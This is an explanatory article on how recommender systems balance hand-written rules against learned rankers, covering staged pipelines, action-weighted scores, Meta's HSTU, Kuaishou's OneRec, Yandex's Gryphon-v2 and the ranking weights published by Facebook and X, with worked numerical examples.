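# Rule-based constraints versus learned objectives in recommender system design

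## How a recommender chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that picks which few items from a large collection to show a particular person. Recommenders fill the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, order the feeds of Instagram and X, and suggest products in online shops. They can use a learned ranker, which is a model that learns from records of user behaviour and scores each item for a given user. They can also use explicit rules, which are instructions written by people, such as "newest first" or "hide blocked accounts", that change what appears and that anyone can read without running the model. Nearly every large system contains both, and its designers have to decide which choices to leave to the model and which to write as rules.

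The balance has shifted from rules towards learning, though unevenly. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) gives GroupLens, from 1994, as an early example of an information-filtering tool. Online shops then took up collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar records bought or liked. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings for a public contest. The contestants popularised matrix factorisation, which infers hidden attributes of films, and viewers' tastes for them, from the ratings alone. Social media platforms were late to adopt learning. In 2010 Facebook still ordered its feed by a formula that engineers had set by hand, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Models that predict each user's actions soon replaced it. The newest designs, such as TIGER and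 OneRec (discussed in Yan and Li's *ReAlign*, 2026), are generative recommenders, which produce recommended items one after another, as a language model produces words.

### One request, stage by stage

A service with billions of items cannot run its best model on all of them whenever someone opens the app. Industrial recommenders therefore work in stages, each passing fewer items to the next. Zou and Sun (2025), who reviewed 228 industrial papers in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, attribute this design to delay, since better recommendations are useless if they take minutes to arrive. Meta (2023) described the stages behind Instagram's Explore page, which shows people posts mostly from accounts they do not follow.

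Automated moderation filters remove some items from the pool for every user before anyone requests recommendations (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022, *How Platform Recommenders Work*). People write the policy that defines the forbidden categories, and classifiers, often learned ones, identify the posts that belong to them.

When a user opens Instagram's Explore, retrieval gathers a few thousand candidates, or posts it might show. Some come from rules of thumb, such as "take what is trending". Others come from a pair of neural networks called two towers. One network turns Instagram's data about the user into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. Training adjusts both until a user's numbers are close to those of posts the user is likely to engage with. Because the networks work separately, Instagram can compute the posts' numbers in advance, and when the request comes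 it needs only the user's numbers and a search for the nearest posts. But neither network can use facts about the user and the post together, which are usually the most informative. People set how many items each source supplies and how the sources are mixed. On Twitter in 2023, this stage cut hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500, on average half of them from accounts the user followed.

Filters then remove ineligible candidates. X (2026), Twitter's successor, lists filters for posts that are too old, have already been seen by the user, come from blocked accounts or contain muted words. These filters don't need predictions, but X also filters out spam, which it detects with learned classifiers. Even a simple rule like "remove spam" can therefore depend on a model.

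Ranking comes next, and Explore does it in two passes. A light model first narrows the thousands of candidates to the best 100. It is trained to predict which posts a second, heavier model would place near the top. For each of the 100, the heavy model then estimates how likely the user is to click, like, ask to see less of the same, and so on. Meta cites the ability to retrain these networks every hour as a reason for using them.

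A ranking of this kind scores each post separately, so posts from one author the user likes could fill the whole screen. Re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole. For example, Meta might forbid two posts in a row from one author, and Thorburn and colleagues report that YouTube has tried allowing at most *n* similar videos in every *m*. Jannach thinks re-ranking an accuracy-optimised list is probably the most common way to balance accuracy against aims like diversity.

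A model can learn this last stage too. Yan and Li score a whole list by multiplying each item's value by the probability that the user scrolls to its position, then adding the results. If a fifth of users leave at each position, 64% reach the third, so an item there counts for 0.64 of its value. A second model then learns to produce lists with high totals. Each item's value still depends on weights that people set by hand, as in the systems this design is meant to improve on.

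### The score

Those weights belong to a formula that most large platforms share in some version:

score(user, item) = Σ over actions *a* of *w*(*a*) × P(*a* | user, item)

P(*a* | user, item) is the predicted probability that this user will take action *a* on this item. The action weight *w*(*a*) multiplies that probability. Unwelcome actions, such as asking to see less, get negative weights.

Suppose a like has weight 1, a comment 5 and "see less" −20 (invented figures). The model gives post A a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a comment and 0.2% of "see less", so A scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.11. Post B has a 4% chance of a like, 3% of a comment and the same 0.2% of "see less", so it scores 0.04 + 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.15 and ranks above A. If someone lowers the weight of comments to 1, the predictions stay the same, but A now scores 0.07 and B 0.03, so A ranks first.

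The weights multiply probabilities, and some actions are far rarer than others, so the weights are not exchange rates between actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a commentary on X's code, points out that a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score at all. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of sharing it, and the share weight is ten times the like weight, sharing adds only a fifth as much to the score as liking.

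Platforms also vary how they combine the terms. Instagram (2020) once multiplied them instead of adding them, raising the probability of a like to one power and the probability that the user would not reject the post to another. With multiplication, near-certain rejection pulls the score towards zero however probable a like is, whereas in a sum a large enough positive term can outweigh a negative one.

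A model learns the probabilities from millions of recorded actions. People usually choose the weights, because no user action shows how much a comment should count relative to a like. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how, at Pinterest and elsewhere, engineers test weights in repeated experiments, managers pick among the results, and one set then applies to all users for a long time. Changing the weights often takes weeks or months.

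Software can take over part of this work, while people set the aims and limits of the search. Meta uses Bayesian optimisation, a search procedure that tries settings on live traffic to raise a chosen metric without hurting others by more than a chosen amount. *ACT (2025)* recomputes weights on a regular schedule, such as daily, within similar guardrails. Yang, Zhou and Zhuang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, let a model set the weights for Pinterest's advertisements, arguing that hand-tuning is simple and interpretable but often gives poor results. For Pinterest's home feed, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to pick one of 49 pairs of weights for two kinds of action at each request. Successful sessions, a core engagement measure there, rose by 0.13%. People still chose the 49 pairs, all the other weights and the balance between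 the two goals.

### Five kinds of explicit rule

The action weight is one of five kinds of rule that recur in these systems.

| Kind of rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility filter | Removes an item from consideration | Drop posts that contain a word the user has muted |
| Quota or spacing rule | Limits how often, or how close together, similar items appear | Never show two posts in a row by the same author |
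| Score multiplier | Scales the score of a class of items | Double the score of posts by paying subscribers |
| Action weight | Sets how much one predicted action counts | Count a comment five times as much as a like |
| Ordering rule | Fixes the order directly | Newest first |

Rules differ in how firmly they bind. A filter or a strict spacing rule applies whatever the model predicts, and an ordering rule needs no score. A multiplier or a weight only shifts the ranking, and its effect is hard to predict. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by between two and four. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan warns against reading this as two to four times the audience. Reach also depends on which posts compete and how users react, so the gain could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold.

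### Two ways to test a recommender

Engineers usually first use past data to test whether a learned ranker beats a rule, or a new weight beats an old one. They hide some of each user's recorded actions, have the system produce a list from the rest, and check how many of the hidden items it recovers. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation (2026)* defines the two usual measures. Recall@K is the fraction of relevant items that appear in the first K places. If a reader clicked two of the hidden articles and a list of five contains one of them, recall@5 is 0.5. NDCG@K also accounts for position. In its usual form, a relevant item in place *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1), and the total is divided by the best total possible. If the two clicked articles are in places 1 and 3, NDCG@5 is 1.5/1.63, or 0.92. It falls to 0.50 if they are in places 4 and 5, although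 recall@5 is 1 in both cases.

The other method is the A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of the live system and compares what they do. On a large platform, it can detect very small differences. *E2E-GRec* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 0.133% gain in how long users stayed, in tests on TikTok's production traffic.

Tests on past data and live tests can rank the same systems differently. Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues (2026), in *ZoRRO*, used both to compare a short formula, also called ZoRRO, with a neural network called NRMS at the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. The formula adds up an article's similarity to each article the reader has opened, then multiplies the sum by a factor that shrinks with the article's age. At the best setting they found, a day-old article keeps about 70% of its weight. ZoRRO has two adjustable numbers, compared with 323,152 in NRMS.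 On past data, ZoRRO scored slightly higher, with an NDCG@10 of 52.58 to 52.19 on a scale of 100. In six days of live testing in November 2024, with more than 200,000 readers for each system, readers clicked on 4.33% of NRMS's recommendations and 4.19% of ZoRRO's.

Kruse and colleagues suggest this happened because the past data came mostly from the front page, where fresh news does well, while the live test filled a slot further down, where ZoRRO's preference for recent articles probably helped less. The offline test was still right about the large differences. It ranked both systems above a simple list of the most popular articles, which drew clicks on only 2.96% of its recommendations in the live test. In the offline test, pure newest-first order put a clicked article above an unclicked one only 51.68% of the time, barely better than chance.

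A more general problem with past data is that users can only click on what some earlier system showed them. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, measured how much this matters for films. They ranked 97 model configurations by the usual offline test and again by the judgements of 51 people who had rated their interest in a much fuller set of films. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was at most 0.43 for any version of the offline test, and at most 0.29 for short lists of ten. That is weak support for the small gains that many papers report. But Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, found some offline measures that did track clicks and units sold at the German online shop OTTO.

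Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) show in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that A/B tests can pick the worse algorithm more often than an offline test does. An offline test judges both algorithms on the same data, so some of the error is common to both and cancels in the comparison. An A/B test uses separate groups of users, so its errors don't cancel in this way. A harder problem is that few A/B tests run long enough to show slow effects. Narayanan reports that Facebook found sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, which is longer than most tests last. A/B tests also can't detect a harm to society at large, because it affects the comparison group too.

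### Readable, legible, auditable

Critics often call a recommender opaque without separating three questions: whether a person can read the model, whether the company has stated the objective (the quantity it trains or tunes the system to maximize), and whether any rule constrains the output. Nobody can read Explore's neural networks. Meta has published the form of the score, though its 2023 account gives no values for the weights, and a ban on consecutive posts by one author would hold whatever the networks predict. ZoRRO's formula, by contrast, fits on one line, though a language model may supply the measure of similarity. Its developers name the accuracy measure they tuned it for, but no rule limits its mix of topics. Although the formula has no term for news, 47.2% of ZoRRO's recommendations in the live test were news, against 21.3% for NRMS.

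A system is legible if a person can predict its behaviour from reading its description, and a readable formula does not always make this possible. A newest-first feed is legible because anyone who knows the rule and the posts can write out the order in advance. Narayanan notes that this does not make the feed neutral, since accounts with a large following still tend to gain more.

A system is auditable when outsiders can check what it does, which takes more than a description. Twitter's March 2023 release included code and, separately, the weights of its engagement formula, but left out the trained models and the user data on privacy grounds. Outsiders could therefore see how the score combined its parts, but could not run the ranker to find out why a particular post had reached a particular user. Narayanan concludes that publishing such a system's code reveals little about its effects.

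Kruse and colleagues counted NRMS's live recommendations and found that 41.1% were sports stories. An outsider with the same log could repeat the count without examining any of the network's 323,152 parameters.

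## Rankers that learn from user behaviour

Engineers used to design most of a learned ranker's inputs by hand. A ranker at Meta took in a vast number of these features, such as how often a user had clicked on posts about a given topic, and many of them changed with every click. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Meta replaced these features with the raw history of user actions they were computed from.

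### From features to histories

Their design, called HSTU, is related to the transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. Its input is a sequence that alternates items with the user's actions, such as a post, a like, another post, then a skip. Facts that change slowly, such as which accounts the user follows, are added to the sequence when they change. The design leaves out click rates and other running counts, because a large enough model can infer them from the history. To score a candidate, the system adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model outputs a probability for each action the user might take next. A platform can then multiply these probabilities by action weights as before. X's Phoenix model takes a similar approach.

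Meta had to change the transformer to make this work. A standard transformer spreads a fixed amount of attention over the past items, so someone who has watched one cookery video can look much like someone who has watched fifty. Meta's version, HSTU, doesn't fix the total, so it preserves the strength of the interest. On simulated data, this change raised the share of cases in which the right item ranked in the top ten from 6.2% to 8.9%.

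Training compares each prediction with what the user did. The usual loss, the number that training tries to make small, is binary cross-entropy, which Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, give in this form:

loss = −Σ over logged examples of [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the predicted probability of an action, and *y* is 1 if the user took the action and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a post. If the user likes it, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If the user scrolls past, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. Designers have to choose which actions the model predicts, but they don't have to specify what makes a post likeable.

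In A/B tests on a platform with billions of users, the new ranker raised the main engagement measure by 12.4% and the main consumption measure by 4.4%. These gains are far larger than the 0.13% that Pinterest and TikTok reported for their changes, though the measures differ. In retrieval, the new model raised the same two measures by 6.2% and 5.0% when Meta added it to the existing sources, and by 5.1% and 1.9% when it replaced the main source.

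The hand-made features had helped the old ranker. When Zhai and colleagues removed them, its normalised entropy on the main engagement measure worsened from 0.4982 to 0.5053. Normalised entropy is a rescaled cross-entropy on which lower is better and a change of 0.001 matters. The new ranker reached 0.4845 without those features, but it was also 285 times as complex to compute, so the comparison changed both the features and the amount of computation. With little computing power, the old design could still perform better. Longer histories need still more computation. According to *Massive Memorization with Hundreds of Trillions of Parameters*, histories of 10,000 to 100,000 items generally improve a model but strain response times and hardware budgets.

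### How OneRec makes a recommendation

HSTU left retrieval and ranking as separate tasks. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose two main feeds reach 400 million people a day, tried to merge them. In *OneRec*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that each stage of a conventional recommender limits the next, since a ranker cannot recommend a video that retrieval has missed. In *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou's engineers add that hundreds of goals had been added to their old system at different stages, and that models of different sizes could conflict even when they had the same goal. Engineers repeatedly fixed one stage and caused problems in another. Communication and storage used more than half of the resources for serving recommendations.

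OneRec first gives every video a short code. A neural network converts the caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames into lists of numbers, and it is trained to produce similar numbers for videos that appeal to the same users. A clustering procedure then sorts the videos into, for example, 8,192 groups, and the group's index becomes the first part of the code. The procedure subtracts the group's average from each video's numbers and clusters the remainders to get the second part, then repeats this for the third. The first part marks a broad category and the others narrow it down. Three parts with 8,192 values each allow about 550 billion codes, far more than Kuaishou has videos. Because similar videos share parts of their codes, what the model learns about one carries over to others.

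A second network generates codes for a particular user. Its input includes the user's age and gender, the last 20 videos, up to 256 that drew a strong positive response, and a compressed record of a viewing history that can run to 100,000 videos. It produces the three parts in order. The loss is again a cross-entropy, this time on the code of a video from the log:

loss = −Σ over *j* = 1, 2, 3 of log P(part *j* | earlier parts, user's history)

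If the network gives the three correct parts probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the whole code has a probability of 0.01 and the loss is 4.61. For each request, the system produces 512 candidates using beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial codes at each step.

At this point the generator can only imitate the old recommender, which chose the videos in the log. Kuaishou therefore adds reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make its highly rewarded outputs more likely. For a random 1% of users, the generator proposes 512 videos, and a reward model gives each a preference score (P-Score). Training uses each video's score minus the average for that user's videos, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. If four videos score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the middle two alone.

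The P-Score is Kuaishou's replacement for the hand-tuned weighted sum, which its engineers describe as inaccurate and impersonal. The reward model has a branch for each kind of action, such as a long view or a like, and a final layer that merges the branches into a single probability *p*. Its main loss compares this one number with every action:

loss = Σ over actions *a* of *w*(*a*) × [−*y*(*a*) log *p* − (1 − *y*(*a*)) log(1 − *p*)]

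Engineers adjust the weights *w*(*a*) until *p* is a better predictor of all the actions. A little algebra shows how much of the old formula survives. For a given user and video, the value of *p* that minimises the expected loss is

*p* = Σ *w*(*a*) P(*a*) / Σ *w*(*a*)

which is a weighted average of the action probabilities. With perfect training, the P-Score would put videos in exactly the order that the old kind of formula gives with the same weights. Real training is imperfect, and the final layer also receives information about the user and the video, so the two orders can differ. But people still choose the weights, which now act during training.

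### What the merged systems gained

Kuaishou tested two versions of OneRec for a week. One showed the generator's top results, and the other used the reward model to select among the generated candidates. The table gives the changes relative to the old pipeline, and an extra column gives a stricter comparison. Kuaishou treats a change of 0.1% in time spent in the app as statistically significant.

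| Measure | Generator alone | With reward-model selection | With selection, against a pipeline without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app, Kuaishou | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.20% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | −2.00% | +2.43% | +0.88% |
| Follows, Kuaishou | −2.88% | +3.24% | +1.29% |
| Time in app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.06% | +1.24% | +0.55% |
| Likes, Kuaishou Lite | −2.64% | +1.49% | −1.71% |

On its own, the generator matched the old pipeline on time in the app and did worse on likes and follows. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, cite the same two figures for time, +0.01% and +0.54%, and conclude that OneRec's best version uses the generator as a retrieval stage again. That seems right, and it counts against the idea that a single step can do everything. It counts less against the complaint about conflicting goals, because the selector applies the same P-Score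 that trained the generator.

The last column matters because Kuaishou tested OneRec only on traffic where its old system had been showing leftover candidates from earlier requests to save computing power at busy times. Some of the gain therefore came from replacing stale recommendations with fresh ones. When Kuaishou compared OneRec with a group that always received fresh results from the old pipeline, the gain in time spent shrank by more than half in both apps. By subtraction, the generator alone would have trailed the old pipeline with fresh results by about 0.3% on the main app.

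The savings are easier to credit to the new design. *OneRec Technical Report* puts OneRec's operating cost at 10.6% of the old pipeline's. When serving recommendations, OneRec used 28.8% of its processors' peak capacity, compared with 11.2% for the old ranking model. According to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about 98% of the first version's computation went on processing the user's history and only 2% on generating the recommendation. The second version's simpler design cut total computation by 94%. That version, which also used a new reward, raised time in the app by another 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite.

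*Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Tikhonovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a later live test at Yandex Music, in which a single model replaced a full pipeline of more than 15 candidate generators, a preliminary ranker and a final ranker for 8% of eligible listeners. The number of people who listened for at least seven minutes a day rose by 1.41%, and total listening time by 1.62%. The share of unfinished tracks fell by 9.65%. Response times stayed about the same.

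The single model still proposes and ranks tracks separately, though. One part generates 1,024 codes, and another scores up to 1,200 corresponding tracks, reusing the same summary of the listener's history. The engineers trained the second part, mostly on tracks the generator had proposed, to copy the scores of a larger ranker that needed too much computation to run live.

Lipkina and colleagues used past data to measure how often each method ranked the better-received of two tracks first, giving more weight to pairs with a bigger difference in response. Guessing would score 0.5. The generator's own probabilities scored 0.548 and the ranking part scored 0.589. An earlier version, whose ranking part had the same structure but learned only from the next item in the log, scored 0.553. Generators thus seem better at finding candidates than at ordering them, which fits Kuaishou's result. One model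 can still do both if part of it is trained to rank.

The live test cannot show which change produced the gain, because Gryphon-v2 introduced a new design, a new training method and updates every ten minutes all at once. The test covered one feed over a short period, and Lipkina and colleagues did not measure the variety of artists or the exposure of obscure tracks.

### What the logs leave out

Users can only react to what a recommender showed them, which distorts both training and tests on past data. If a system never shows a user any videos about beekeeping, the log contains no sign that they would have enjoyed one, and the system is unlikely to start showing them. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the generator can propose videos that the old system did not show. But the reward model that scores them was also trained on logged reactions, so its scores should be least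 reliable for the kinds of video that users rarely saw.

Feedback on a model's own recommendations can also help by correcting some of its mistakes. Kuaishou trained one version of OneRec-V2 on users' reactions to the old pipeline's recommendations and another on a mixture that included reactions to OneRec's own. Compared with the first OneRec, comments on the main app fell by 5.0% with the old pipeline's data alone and rose by 6.4% with the mixture. Time in the app rose in both cases, slightly more with the mixture.

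Logs also leave out what else a user would have been happy with, because they record only what the user chose next. Chen and colleagues studied a common kind of reinforcement learning that rewards a generator for proposing the logged item and penalises the other candidates proposed with it. Many of those candidates are good recommendations that this user happened not to pick but similar users often did. On Amazon data for office products, the training improved the top of the list, raising NDCG@10 from 11.59% to 12.55%. But the share of test cases with the right item in the top 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. The same trade-off appeared on four other datasets, though it was usually milder.

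Removing the penalties eliminated both the drop and the gain. Chen and colleagues had more success adding a term to the loss function that preserves the original order of items outside the sampled candidates. This recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points and kept the improvement at the top. The result may not carry over to Kuaishou, because OneRec's P-Score can reward a video that the user has never seen, but it applies to many systems that treat their logs as the correct answers.

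Even a complete log would record only what people do, which is a stand-in for what they value. Viewing time, for instance, favours long videos. OneRec-V2 therefore compares the time a user spent on a video with the time they spent on others of similar length. Videos in the top quarter of these scores get a reward of +1, videos the user marks as disliked get −1, and the rest have no effect. This rule is hand-written, and the choice of rule changes what the system promotes. In tests on the main app, training with this reward raised comments by 0.9% over the first OneRec, while training with a learned reward model raised them by 15.5%. Time in the app rose by about 0.3% in both cases. These results don't measure which feed was better for users, which would require surveys or field experiments.

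A generator can also raise its reward without making the recommendations much better, a problem called reward hacking. In one OneRec experiment, the reward was the predicted chance that a user would watch a video. A change in the training method raised that prediction by 5.6%, but time spent in the app rose by only 0.04%. *OneRec Technical Report* attributes the gap to a poorly chosen reward and slight reward hacking.

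### Rare items

Learned systems have more trouble with items that few people have chosen, because the log contains little about them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail*, testing two generative recommenders on Amazon shopping data and a music log. They defined the long tail as the least frequent 80% of items. These items made up more than half of the correct answers in the tests, but when one of them was the correct answer, the recommenders included it in a list of 50 candidates only 5–12% of the time.

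Part of the cause is beam search, which scores the start of a code by the combined probability of all the items whose codes begin that way. In an invented example, the search can keep only two first parts. One leads to ten popular songs with a 4% chance each, 40% in total. Another leads to ten songs at 3% each, 30% in total. A third leads to a single rare song at 5%. The search drops the third, although its song is more likely than any of the others. Widening the search helps little. On Amazon's industrial and scientific products, going from 50 candidates to 75 brought in 66 more rare correct answers, but the total number of rare correct answers in the top ten went from 96 to 95.

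Better retrieval alone would not have solved this. Huang and colleagues gave the generators 25 extra rare items per user, chosen because other people had often picked them together with items in the user's history. These additions included 98 to 159 correct answers, depending on the dataset and model. When the generators ranked items by their own probabilities, at most nine of those answers reached the top ten.

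Their remedy adds the 25 rare items to the candidates, then raises the score of rare items according to counts of how often they occur together with the user's past choices. The generator needs no retraining, and its first recommendation stays in place. The remedy raised the share of rare correct answers in the top ten by 2.5 to 13.3 percentage points in the four main comparisons. The hit rate for all items stayed level in one comparison and improved in the other three, while the extra steps added 11–16% to the response time. The evidence comes only from past data, but it gives some reason to doubt that hand-made parts mainly hold recommenders back, because a readable table of counts supplied something the large model had failed to learn.

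Kuaishou had a related problem with new videos. In one test, OneRec-V2 answered every request from a group of users, instead of only those the old system would have served from its cache. Compared with the first OneRec, comments rose by 29.2% and likes by 15.0% on the main app. But views of videos new to the system fell by 44.7% there and by 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* describes this as a critical challenge. A week-long test of engagement could easily fail to show its importance, since creators who find no audience may take more than a week to stop posting.

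### What people still decide

Engineers call OneRec and Gryphon-v2 end-to-end because one trained model performs most of the steps that turn a user's history into a recommendation. People still define what counts as success and choose the records the model learns from.

| System | Which actions count | What training rewards or the ranking favours | Which records engineers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
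| First OneRec paper (Deng and colleagues) | Watching, liking, collecting, sharing | Lists that a reward model scores highly | Sessions that meet criteria such as five or more videos watched and a minimum total viewing time |
| OneRec (*OneRec Technical Report*) | Views, long views, likes and others | A high P-Score, with a chosen weight for each action | In the later phase of training, the half of sessions with the longest play time |
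| OneRec-V2 (*OneRec-V2 Technical Report*) | Play time and dislikes | The top quarter by adjusted play time | For reinforcement learning, that top quarter and the dislikes |
| Gryphon-v2 (Lipkina and colleagues) | Likes and long listens without a dislike | A sum of several predicted scores, with fixed weights | In the tests on past data, requests with at least one success |

The choice of training data can matter as much as the reward. Kuaishou's engineers drop the half of sessions with the shortest play time, so the generator learns to imitate sessions in which people kept watching. Someone who finds one useful video and leaves satisfied may contribute no training data at this stage. OneRec also has hand-written rewards for producing valid codes and for meeting business aims.

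Moving such choices into training makes them slower to revise. With a weighted sum, an engineer can change one number and the next request will use it. To make comments count for more throughout OneRec, engineers have to change a weight in the reward model's loss, retrain that model, and then train the generator on the new scores. Gryphon-v2 avoids some of this work by keeping its final weights outside the network.

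## Hand-set rules at Facebook and X

Engineers can read and quickly change an action weight that stays outside the network, but they may not be able to predict its effect. Facebook's staff argued about their weights in writing, and reporters published parts of the debate in 2021. X has since released its own weights, so outsiders can now try to predict their effects.

### Facebook's points for interaction

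In 2017 Facebook began ranking posts with each emoji reaction, such as "love", "sad" or "angry", worth five likes. The figure comes from internal documents described in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the choice reasonable because people pick these reactions less often than the default like, so choosing one shows more interest.

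By the end of that year, people were commenting, liking and resharing less than they used to. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook responded in December with a plan to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a measure that gave points to each kind of interaction. When Facebook explained the change publicly a month later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted the site to be "good for people's well-being", even if people spent less time there (SiliconANGLE, 2018). The feed would favour posts that started conversations and demote public posts from businesses.

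A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, according to The Wall Street Journal (2021). These values did not distinguish congratulatory comments from insulting ones.

Staff soon warned that the change was making posts on Facebook angrier. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were rewriting their posts to provoke outrage, because it brought comments and reactions. A team of data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They also blamed the heavy weight on reshares, which were unusually likely to contain misinformation or violent content.

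Data from outside the company are consistent with this account but don't prove it. About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. Nieman Lab, which reported the findings, cautioned that such material might have risen without the change, and NewsWhip had no comparison group of users with the old feed.

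At least one Facebook staff member who knew about the extra weight on reactions predicted the direction of the problem. This person feared that the weight would produce more controversial posts than agreeable ones and let in spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Bernoff's *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict* also calls the outcome completely predictable from the scoring, but it is weaker evidence because it was written after the documents had come out.

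That prediction required knowing which posts attract which reactions, which can't be learned from the weight alone. The same weight of five also supports a more optimistic prediction. The Cato Institute points out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so most of the extra points went to posts that people loved. Both predictions can be true, because posts that made people angry also gained on posts that people only liked.

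The publishers' response was harder to foresee. A new weight at first reorders existing posts, but within months people are writing posts to suit it, and the formula doesn't show what they will write. Facebook later cut the weight of an "angry" reaction to four times that of a like, and eventually to zero. That removed one reward for provoking people, but an angry comment could still earn points as a comment.

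### X opens its code

Twitter's March 2023 code release revealed a similar formula. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to ernests's *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. The code also included the explicit boost for subscribers' posts. Some readers mistook a list of boosts for the rules of the main feed. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* explains that these boosts belonged to a search tool, which also fetched candidates from followed accounts. However, Twitter had once used some of the related code for ranking.

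X published a rebuilt system on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised it ten days earlier and said that updates would follow every four weeks. According to the accompanying description, X had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", and Phoenix, the learned ranker, would do "all the heavy lifting". The January code showed which predictions went into the score but not the values of the weights.

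X repeated the claim in an update on 15 May. It added a small trained version of Phoenix that outsiders could run, classifiers for spam and rule-breaking posts, and the code that places advertisements. The weights were still missing, as helloai noted at the time in *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

X published the ranking weights and many of the filters on 13 August, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began to offer regular posters a file listing any labels it had put on their account or posts. Nobody outside X can confirm that it runs exactly the code it publishes, which limits what auditors can establish from the release.

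### Scoring two posts

*X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists the August weights, and Social Media Today gives matching figures. Copying a post's link has the largest positive weight, 20. Replies, quotes and private shares have a weight of 5, following the author 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The negative weights are larger in magnitude: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which it calls the out-of-network factor.

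Suppose post A comes from a followed account and post B from a stranger. B is more likely to start an argument. It is three times as likely as A to get a reply and ten times as likely to be reported. The table uses invented probabilities and leaves out the smaller terms.

| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: contribution | B: probability | B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
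| Reply | 5 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.001 | −0.234 |
| Sum | | | 0.167 | | 0.111 |
| After the out-of-network factor | | | 0.167 | | 0.083 |

A scores twice as high as B. If X dropped the report weight, B would score higher, at 0.259 to A's 0.190. A formula that rewards replies without penalising reports therefore favours the argument, much as Facebook's researchers found with comments.

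The penalty only works if Phoenix can predict very rare events. B would overtake A if B's predicted chance of a report fell from 0.1% to just under 0.053%, or about one in 1,900. Readers can see the −234 penalty in the code, but the ranking depends on whether a neural network can tell those two probabilities apart.

The penalty also depends on the viewer. For a user who enjoys arguments and almost never reports anyone, the chance of reporting B might be 0.01%, the same as for A. B would then score 0.241 and rank first. In *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, codepointer concludes from the January code that provocative posts go mostly to people who tolerate them. According to the same walkthrough, an angry quotation counts as a positive action because the score has one term for all quotations, whatever their tone.

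X warns in a long code comment that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains why people were wrong to claim, after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The formula never subtracts a fixed amount for each report, so ten people reporting a post do not directly take 2,340 off its score. Their reports could still affect it by other routes, such as the model's training data or separate moderation systems.

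Even people who read the code closely can easily mistake the weights for points awarded per action. codepointer's walkthrough correctly describes the score as a sum of weighted probabilities, but then explains why controversial posts survive by multiplying an invented 10,000 likes and 100 blocks by invented weights. Social Media Today describes replies as worth around five points "per action".

The weights also compensate for how rare each action is, so the gap between −234 for a report and −31.2 for a block may exist because reports are rarer, rather than because X considers them seven times as serious. Telling these explanations apart would require the typical probability of each action as well as the weights.

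### What changed after August

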